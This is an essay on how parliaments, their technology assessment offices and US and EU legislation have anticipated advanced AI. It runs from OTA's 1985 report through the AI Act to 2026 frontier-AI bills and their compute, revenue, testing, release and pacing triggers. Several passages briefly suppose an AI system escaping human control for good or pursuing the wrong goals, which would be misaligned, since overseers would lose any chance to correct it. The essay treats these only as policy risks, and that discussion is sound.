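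The Committee for the Future in Finland's Parliament believes that waiting until new technologies are mature and certain means being hopelessly late, but its own method makes it difficult to act earlier. The volunteers can post only what somebody has published, and Linturi admitted in 2016 that some subjects become news only once they are already important. The 2013 group also missed things because no member followed them.

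The attention a technology already receives affects its score as well as the search. In the 2018 method, a technology reaches maturity grade 5 when several well-funded competitors are developing it for production, or when a production prototype is nearly finished and somebody has invested in launching it. The 2013 formula used published research and patents as evidence of interest. These measures are sensible because investors and scientists often know what is promising, but they push a ranking towards what many people already believe. In the English edition of the first list, Linturi and colleagues acknowledged that its top entries were mostly technologies that had already been noticed. Neural networks reached first place six years after the 2012 contest, when the largest technology companies had already rebuilt many of their products around them.

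An AI system would help with some of this by reading far more sources than 213 volunteers can, in more languages, and by continuing to cover topics such as fuel cells after people lose interest in them. But it can only find what somebody has published. If a company has tested a new capability and told nobody outside, there is no link to post, and under the 2018 rules an impact without tangible evidence scores zero.

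## What did parliamentary offices say about advanced AI before it arrived?

Parliamentary offices have advised legislators on AI since at least 1985, and they were often right about its effects on jobs, privacy and legal liability. But until late 2022 they mostly expected robots and programs built for a single task, and they did not prepare members for one model that could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. In 2016, a politician included a warning about losing control of AI in a draft for the European Parliament, but members removed the warning.

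OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a convenient reference point because it first gave the public easy access to a large language model. Some software developers had been using an earlier one, GPT-3, since June 2020.

### What Congress learned in 1985

*Information Technology R&D* (1985), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), included AI as one of its four case studies. Two House committees, one responsible for science and the other for energy and commerce, had asked OTA to study American computing research.

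The first commercial AI products had just appeared after about 25 years of research. They included expert systems, which apply rules people have written, and programs that let users question a database in English. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought these products were useful for only a limited range of jobs. It used the word "speculative" for machines that could adapt to situations their designers had not anticipated.

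The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worried mainly about hype. The Defense Department planned to spend $600 million over five years on AI and related hardware for driverless vehicles, pilots' assistants and battle management. OTA pointed out that the Moon landing had mainly been an engineering problem, whereas this programme needed scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. It also feared that expensive failures would discredit the whole field. By the end of the 1980s the market for specialised AI computers had collapsed and the department had cut its AI spending, so OTA's caution was justified.

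OTA also warned that companies would draw AI researchers out of the universities and that commercial secrecy could restrict the flow of results. In the three branches of AI with the best commercial prospects, about 60 professors at the top universities were producing some 30 PhDs a year, and half of those graduates went to industry. OTA asked whether scientists should consider the public interest when they choose what to research.

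OTA did not foresee which technique would succeed. It treated AI largely as storing knowledge in symbols and rules, while today's models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data. The paper that popularized the standard way of training these networks came out in 1986. OTA did notice that cheaper computer memory was removing some of AI's old obstacles, which is about as close as it came to anticipating the technique that succeeded.

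Nobody seems to have traced a law or a budget to the AI chapter.

### From imagined robots to a request for a law

The European Parliament can ask the European Commission to propose a law. In January 2015 its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI, which met ten times and heard from scientists, lawyers and interest groups, according to *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017).

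Parliament also has its own technology assessment panel, STOA (Science and Technology Options Assessment). STOA commissioned a foresight study of "cyber-physical systems" at a request from within Parliament (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, *New study on the Ethics of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2016). These are networks of computers, robots and AI that act on the physical world, such as driverless cars, drones and care robots. STOA held a scenario workshop on 18 February 2016 (Maastricht University, *Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems*, 2016). The scenarios in Technopolis Group's *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) ran to 2050.

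STOA then applied the scenarios to Parliament's work. A briefing summarised by European Sources Online listed the issues likely to come up in seven policy areas, the committees responsible and the laws that might need review. Members could use this list without reading the scenarios about 2050.

The dates suggest that STOA had less influence on the resulting resolution than the order of publication implies. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member in charge of the subject, finished her draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), on 31 May 2016, and STOA's study came out in June. In it she already asked for a register of advanced robots, a European agency and new liability rules, and she did not cite STOA. The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), cites the study and credits STOA's staff with helping to draw up an ethical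 charter in the annex. The charter was therefore a direct but minor result of STOA's work. The main demands probably came from Delvaux and the working group.

Her draft also warned that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades" in a way that threatened people's ability to control it and even the survival of the species. The file drew 926 amendments, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. In the version that Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017, AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term", and that passage no longer mentioned the dangers to human control and survival. Members kept a general principle that people must always have control over intelligent machines, and a call for research into long-term risks.

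Two other choices limited what the resolution could do about later AI. It required a "smart robot" to have "at least a minor physical support", which hardly describes a chatbot running on remote servers. Parliament also declared that the rules "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics". This ruled out intervening at the stage when a technology is easiest to change, even though Parliament wanted a law that would cope with the next 10 to 15 years.

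(Even the vote is uncertain. EU Reporter gives it as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while Parliament's own summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, has 451 to 138 with 20. Both are comfortable majorities.)

### What the Commission did about it

The Commission could reject Parliament's recommendations but had to give reasons. The day before the vote, research commissioner Carlos Moedas told members that existing laws on machinery, product safety and data already applied to robots. He also said the Commission was evaluating whether the product liability rules still suited new technologies, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. In May 2017 the Commission published a paper with plans for product liability, product safety, driverless cars and research funding, the National Law Review reports. The following year it announced an expert group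 to write ethical guidelines, according to Business Review.

Public debate focused on one line of the resolution, which asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for damage they caused. In April 2018, 162 experts attacked the resolution in an open letter. Delvaux replied, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, that Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the consequences. In October 2020, Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

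The liability law took much longer. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because the member states and Parliament were not going to agree. The EU did adopt a revised product liability directive in 2024, which treats software as a product. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, almost ten years after Parliament's request. The EU never opened a robotics agency, although the Commission set up an AI Office inside its own administration in 2024.

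Parliament's request obliged the Commission to answer and put AI liability on the EU's agenda years before ChatGPT, but it had little visible effect on how anyone built AI.

### What the other offices expected

France's office, OPECST, published a study of AI in March 2017. The two members of parliament who led it, Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot, used the word "démystifiée" (demystified) in the title and sought to dispel much of the fear of superior machines. The first of their 15 proposals was to avoid restricting AI research too tightly by law. The French government then commissioned a separate AI strategy from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament.

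The Dutch Rathenau Instituut had the clearest success. In 2017 it wrote about robots, AI and human rights for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is made up of members of national parliaments. It suggested a right to refuse to be measured, analysed or coached by machines, and a right to meaningful human contact. The Assembly, which cannot make law, included versions of both in a recommendation that April.

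In March 2018 GAO, the US congressional auditor, published its first broad assessment of AI, which the chairman of the House science committee had requested. Its experts concentrated on cybersecurity, driverless vehicles, criminal justice and finance. In 2020 TA-SWISS, the Swiss office, studied AI in work, education, consumption, the media and public administration. That October, Britain's POST published a briefing on whether people can understand how machine learning systems reach decisions.

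STOA came closest to today's worries about frontier AI when it published four essays in March 2018 under the title *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argued that politicians should take seriously the risk that an AI more capable than people would pursue the wrong goals. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger warned of a race between developers. Peter Bentley, a British computer scientist, dismissed such fears as myths. The essays gave members of the European Parliament a fair debate about loss of control almost five years before ChatGPT, but no common advice on what to do about it.

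| Report | Time before ChatGPT | What it anticipated | What it missed | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, February 1985 | 37 years | Disappointment after hype; companies hiring away researchers | Neural networks | Nothing traceable |
| STOA, June 2016 | 6 years | Disputes over liability, privacy and jobs | AI without a body | Requested a law in 2017 |
| OPECST, March 2017 | 5½ years | Need for public research and training | Speed of progress | No law; the government ordered its own strategy |
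| Rathenau Instituut, 2017 | 5½ years | Profiling and manipulation by machines | General-purpose models | Assembly recommended new rights |
| GAO, March 2018 | 4½ years | AI in cyberattack and defence; biased data | General-purpose models | Nothing traceable |
| STOA essays, March 2018 | 4½ years | Loss of control; races between developers | No agreed advice | Nothing traceable |
| TA-SWISS, April 2020 | 2½ years | Automated decisions in offices, schools and media | General-purpose models | No general AI law |
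| POST, October 2020 | 2 years | Decisions that nobody can explain | General-purpose models | Nothing traceable |

Blaming the offices for most of these gaps would be unfair, because in 2017 hardly anyone expected that training a model to predict the next word would produce something that could also program and translate. The excuse is weaker for 2020, because by then two early signs were public. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and withheld the full version for several months because it feared misuse. In January 2020 its researchers published evidence that such models improve predictably with more data and computation.

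### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would regulate AI according to its use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and it listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing. Most duties would depend on the "intended purpose" that a provider gave its system.

Assigning duties according to a system's purpose works for software that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the company that trained it could have escaped most of the duties. A small firm that adapted the model to sort applications would have taken on those duties instead, including responsibility for training data it had never seen. Such models were already in use by then, as developers had had access to GPT-3 for ten months.

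It took more than two and a half years to close the gap:

1. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked the EU to cover general-purpose systems.
2. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among national governments, proposed text that left them out unless somebody gave them a regulated purpose.
3. In May 2022 France, by then in the chair, proposed the opposite. General-purpose systems that people might put to high-risk uses would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements.
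4. The governments' ambassadors settled a common position along these lines on 18 November 2022, leaving the details to the Commission. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after the release of ChatGPT.
5. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for specific duties on the developers of "foundation models", large models that others adapt to many uses.
6. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted, preferring codes of conduct for the developers. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect.
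7. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for the most powerful, which the Act identifies partly by the computation used in training.

Governments had been arguing about general-purpose models for a year, and had agreed their first position, before anyone outside OpenAI could use ChatGPT, so its release is only part of the reason the Act covers these models. The public excitement about ChatGPT probably explains why Parliament went further and put duties on the models' developers.

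The EU was also lucky with its timing. Its AI law was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared, so negotiators could add a chapter. If they had finished in 2022, the new law would have had a large gap, and the Commission would have had to propose an amendment.

STOA's earlier work does not seem to have prompted the change. Parliament's research service published a two-page briefing on general-purpose AI in March 2023, when members were already rewriting the text.

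### Reports since ChatGPT

Parliamentary offices reacted quickly once the technology was public. Germany's TAB published a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after its release, and discussed the paper publicly with the Bundestag's research committee that month. The paper covered how language models work, what schools, offices and hospitals might do with them, and how the models could spread errors and prejudice. The Rathenau Instituut published a study of generative AI that December, and POST briefed members on AI policy in January 2024.

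In November 2024, the Institute of Technology Assessment gave Austria's parliament a monitoring report. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), the report drew attention to modified malicious code and to fraud that generative AI tailors to each victim. The report was useful because both were already problems and have since grown. In the same month, OPECST published 18 recommendations on AI after ChatGPT. Among other things, it wanted France to use its forthcoming international AI summit to move away from a risk-only approach, and to put global governance of AI under the United Nations.

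A joint committee of Ireland's parliament published a first interim report on AI on 16 December 2025. Its 85 recommendations include setting up bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report* (2025). The committee had spent much of that year hearing how AI affects children, older people and people with disabilities.

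None of these reports was mainly about loss of control, AI systems that do AI research, or models that companies have not released. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's list of parliamentary work on AI, which covered 68 countries in May 2026, gives a similar impression. Of the 13 entries from Algeria to Costa Rica, seven mention deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and none mentions any of those three subjects. The entries are short and may leave out what witnesses said at hearings, but they probably reflect the legislators' main interests.

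GAO came closer to the question of unreleased models. In April 2025 it told Congress that the risks of generative AI were hard to state definitively, partly because private developers did not disclose some key technical information. GAO can demand records from federal agencies, but it has no general right to inspect a private company's models. In September 2025 it published a short briefing on AI agents, which cited a test in which the best agent finished only about 30 per cent of a set of software tasks without help. That was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, but a member of Congress who read the briefing a year later would have badly underestimated what agents could do.

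### Did anyone ask?

An office can reply that it answers the questions members put to it. Grunwald describes TAB's work as strictly oriented to the Bundestag's information needs. If the research committee asks about chatbots in schools, TAB can hardly deliver a study of runaway AI instead. The 2017 resolution also supports this defence, since politicians saw a warning about control and removed it. So does the Irish committee, which was free to choose its topics and mostly chose present uses.

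Lack of demand from members is a weaker defence for POST. Members, staff and the board can all suggest topics, according to Bennett, and one test for choosing among them is whether Parliament would have a good briefing before important developments. The Rathenau Instituut has even more freedom. If demand were the whole explanation, the freer offices should have written about loss of control well before TAB did, but there is little sign that they did.

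The offices' working methods partly explain this. For a standard POST briefing, a doctoral student typically spends 13 weeks reviewing published work and interviewing at most 15 people, then condenses the result to 3,600 words. Bennett says interviewees can include people from companies, but a company has no obvious reason to volunteer what its unreleased model can do. The method is good at summarising what experts agree on. Before 2020, most experts thought AI with general abilities was decades away, and an office that reported this faithfully would have reassured its parliament.

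Members also cannot request a study of something they have never heard of, which is why OTA's staff used to suggest subjects to them. But committees can learn about new subjects by calling witnesses and asking follow-up questions. In August 2023 the House of Commons science committee listed a possible threat to human existence among 12 challenges that AI posed for government. In May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election, the committee published its concern about suggestions that some developers had not let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Companies had agreed to such testing at a summit six months earlier, and the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

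## What can a law attach to when the capability does not exist yet?

A legislature cannot describe a capability precisely before it exists, so its law needs a trigger, a condition that people can check and that brings a duty or power into effect. When Britain's Parliament regulated embryo research, it used the embryo's age in days. For frontier AI, legislators can use training computation, the developer's finances, test results, a planned release or training run, or the speed of progress. The laws already in force rely mostly on computation and revenue, which are fairly easy to check but only loosely related to danger.

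### Four laws and three proposals

The EU and three American states have laws aimed at frontier developers. Congress has passed none, but its members had put forward three serious proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

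| Text | Status in December 2026 | Main trigger | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Test for serious risks and reduce them |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days |
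| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much as in California | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | July text: 10²⁶ operations, with tiers by spending on AI | Independent assessment, but no binding federal safety standards |
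| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December 2026 | Planned release | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Planned use, inside or outside the company | Government testing and binding standards |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took seven weeks to turn part of their longer discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The House received the bill on 23 July and referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly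 have to start again in the next one.

### Counting the computation

A compute threshold triggers a rule when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though its developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. California set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and also counts computation spent on later modifications. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did the same, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

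Computation appeals to legislators because developers have to plan it. Before a training run starts, a company knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, though it can only guess what the model will be able to do. But the amount of computation that a given ability requires keeps falling:

1. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.
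2. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's line and below California's. (Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, was about this size.)
3. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability threefold each year. After two years a developer needs only a ninth as much, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The new model can do everything the old one could, but it is under the EU's line.

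The threefold figure is a reasonable assumption. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the slow end, the model in the example would still need 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, just above the line. At the fast end, it would need 1.3 × 10²⁴. They used models released up to 2023, and the pace has probably increased since. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress had sped up drastically since that summer.

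A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies over time, because chips get cheaper and budgets grow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection in October 2026 to a bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" (FLOPs here are arithmetic operations.) He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

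Sacks wanted less coverage, while the worked example suggests that a fixed threshold will soon cover too little. Both can be right because they concern different dangers. Legislators who fear one particular ability, such as helping amateurs to make a biological weapon, should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while those who fear the unknown abilities of the most advanced models should raise it as the frontier moves. The EU's Act leans towards the second approach, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model with a dangerous ability in 2026 will still be dangerous in 2028, even if other models have overtaken it, unless defences have improved.

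Compute thresholds miss some models. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the ability with far less computation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make, but the governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Training computation also doesn't include the computation a model uses after training, when a company lets it reason for longer or runs many copies together.

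Developers count their own training compute. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, if they know them. The threshold is easier to change in Europe than in California. The European Commission can change it through a delegated act, a rule that the main law empowers it to make and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update them.

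### Following the money

California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, did the same. Revenue is easy to audit, and it roughly identifies the companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff.

A revenue threshold also lags behind the technology. OpenAI reportedly had less than $50 million in revenue in 2022, so it would have been far below a $500 million threshold when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. A company with rich investors and no product, or a government-funded laboratory, could train a frontier model without ever reaching the threshold.

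The sponsors of the June draft seem to have noticed this. In July they replaced revenue with spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the spending test limits the bill to "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves smaller firms alone. A spending test would cover a well-funded start-up before it sold anything. Spending is harder to audit than revenue, because a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and data centres count as AI development. Both thresholds need regular updating, because a fixed dollar threshold covers more companies as the industry grows.

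### Testing what the model can do

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, which is what legislators care about. It would cover the model in the worked example that took less computation to train, because that model can do the same things. The EU's Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

Legislators still have to specify which abilities count. The July bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's October draft used the same two figures as the condition for blocking a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten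 over $1 billion* (2026).

Nobody can count these numbers in advance, although they look as firm as 14 days. A tester can find out whether a model breaks into a practice network, but an official then has to judge whether criminals would use it on a hospital, whether they could have managed without it, and how many people might die. A developer with good lawyers could dispute every step of that reasoning. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Sacks thought the same draft covered too many companies. The two criticisms are compatible, because a bill can cover many companies and still give the government little power over them.

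Tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, or that the testers lacked the skill or time to bring out. A model must also be at least partly trained before anyone can test it. By then the developer has paid for that training, and somebody may be able to steal the model.

The three federal proposals differ on who would do the testing. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license. The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside the companies. In the June draft, each large developer had to "retain" its own verifier, which suggests that the companies would choose and pay the people who judged them. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. It has not made audits worthless, but it is a reason to have someone check the verifiers.

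Government testers are more independent, but there have to be enough of them. The federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a budget of $15 million in June, and the sponsors of the June draft wanted to authorise $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. It adds that, with about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

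### Stopping a model at the door

A law can attach to a model's release, which is easy to recognise. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. California's rule is much milder. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, but does not need approval.

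A law that applies only when a model is released does not cover what happens before then. A company can use a new model internally for months, to write code or to help design its successor. Requiring a licence for release may even encourage this, since a company that keeps the model internal avoids the wait for a licence. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, because it largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market.

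A capability can exist while only its makers know about it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but their complaint matches what the House of Commons science committee had written about testers' access two years earlier.

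The SAFE AI draft addresses the gap by requiring tests before a model's first use inside the company as well as before release. The draft will need to define internal use carefully, because engineers constantly run unfinished models to see how training is going. If every such run counted as use, evaluators would have to approve ordinary laboratory work, but if none did, a company could avoid the tests by calling almost any use an experiment. California's lighter approach requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

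### Before training starts

A planned training run is the earliest trigger, and one of the few that can work before any model has the capability. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about planned as well as current training above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its threshold, which can be well before training ends. California's law and the July FRONTIER text both define frontier developers to include companies that have "initiated" training.

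None of the laws in force requires permission to begin a training run. They do give officials some time to prepare tests or ask for the company's safety plan. But the plan for a run shows how big a model will be and very little about what it will do, so a legislature that wanted to refuse permission would be acting on size alone. It would also miss a breakthrough in a run below the size threshold.

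The developer again supplies the information, though a large training run is difficult to hide completely. It uses thousands of chips in data centres that other companies often own, and inspectors could compare the developer's figures with those companies' records. Splitting a run into several smaller ones would be an obvious way around the rule. California's law blocks the simplest version of this by adding together the computing power used for the original training and for any later changes to the same model.

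### Limiting the speed

A trigger based on the rate of progress could apply to a dangerous acceleration even if no one predicted which ability would come next. Under the SAFE AI draft, CAISI could make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model. It could also require a given level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

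In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, define pacing as controlling when developers in a given country build models above a specified capability level. On 7 December, four days after Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, California legislators introduced bills that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

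Measuring a rate takes two measurements on the same scale. If the old model already scored 95 per cent on a test, testers can't use that test to tell whether the new one is slightly better or ten times better. They would have to keep replacing their tests and find a way to compare scores on old and new tests. Only the company has the best data, such as how much faster its own researchers work with the new model, and it would have a reason to report a low figure.

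*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) avoids part of this problem by proposing a limit set in days. It rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

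How much the wait would slow a company down depends on how often it produces new models. If it produces one every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by at most a third to a half, and a wait of 14 days by about 8 per cent. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

An inspector can count days, as in an embryo laboratory, but would first have to establish when the count starts and what the company may not do. Deciding whether a model is "much stronger" requires a capability test. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so a rule against using the new model to build its successor would have to separate that work from a company's other programming, even though the same engineers may do both in one afternoon.

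In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. The waiting period is open to the same charge. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the November plan outside Anthropic. Anthropic has a plausible motive, because it makes some of the strongest models and the order of the leading companies is unlikely to change if they must all wait equally long. But a waiting period puts no burden on a start-up that has no frontier model, and Anthropic has begun with a delay that puts it at some disadvantage. The charge is more convincing against the October draft, whose 10²⁵ threshold would have imposed duties on smaller competitors.

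### Should the rules wait for evidence?

The argument over triggers reflects a disagreement about whether to legislate this early at all. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made the case for waiting in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 but mostly requires companies to disclose information. That position is defensible, because weak evidence can justify requiring companies to report on their models even if it doesn't justify giving the government power to forbid them.

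In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that drastic measures against a speculative superintelligence could themselves do harm, for instance by concentrating AI in a few companies. They would rather make society more resilient to failures and fund research that reduces the uncertainty. Sacks's warning about Silicon Valley is also relevant to concentration, since small companies find compliance harder than large ones do.

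This side has some historical support. The British cloning clause of 1990 named the wrong procedure, and the first draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI by purpose just before models without a single purpose became dominant. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which supports independent verifiers, applies the lesson to AI in a statement collected by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." But he was speaking in favour of the FRONTIER Act, so a person can accept the argument about frozen categories and still want a law now.

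Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), arguing that a legislature which demands evidence first will always be late. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign to keep the harm of smoking in doubt, and they point out that AI companies control much of the evidence regulators would need. They propose starting with laws that produce evidence, such as duties to register models and report incidents.

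Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites a more recent precedent, social media. He says that Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

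The American reaction to Mythos, Anthropic's model with exceptional hacking ability, is evidence for both sides. The White House had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months before Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate afterwards. The evidence changed minds fairly quickly, but it arrived only once the capability existed, and the government's critics learned of it because Anthropic chose to tell them.

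People who want to wait for evidence before legislating have a good reason to support disclosure, testing and incident reports now, because without them the evidence may stay inside the companies. They disagree less about these measures with people who want to legislate early than it seems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even among governments that have otherwise moved away from regulation.

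The remaining disagreement is about powers to block or slow development, and it depends largely on whether society could recover from the first serious failure. If it could, waiting would mostly mean some avoidable damage, and the eventual law would be better informed. If an AI system could escape control for good, legislators would have no later chance to act on the evidence. Nobody can settle this from past experience with airliners or embryos, so people who agree on most of the facts still disagree about the bills.

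### Laws that expect to be wrong

Legislators can also act early and make the law easy to correct, much as Collingridge advised. Review clauses are the mildest way to do this, since a review obliges nobody to change anything. California's annual recommendations on its definitions are frequent enough to be useful, whereas the AI Act as adopted in 2024 did not require a full report on the law until August 2029. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

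An expiry date forces a decision, because the law lapses unless legislators renew it, but its effect depends on what lapses. The June federal draft included a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. When that clause expired, the states would have regained their powers. If a duty to test models expired instead, the public would lose the protection by default, perhaps because a divided Congress had failed to agree. Expiry dates suit moratoriums better than testing duties, since the losses from a ban grow the longer it lasts and its supporters should have to justify it again.

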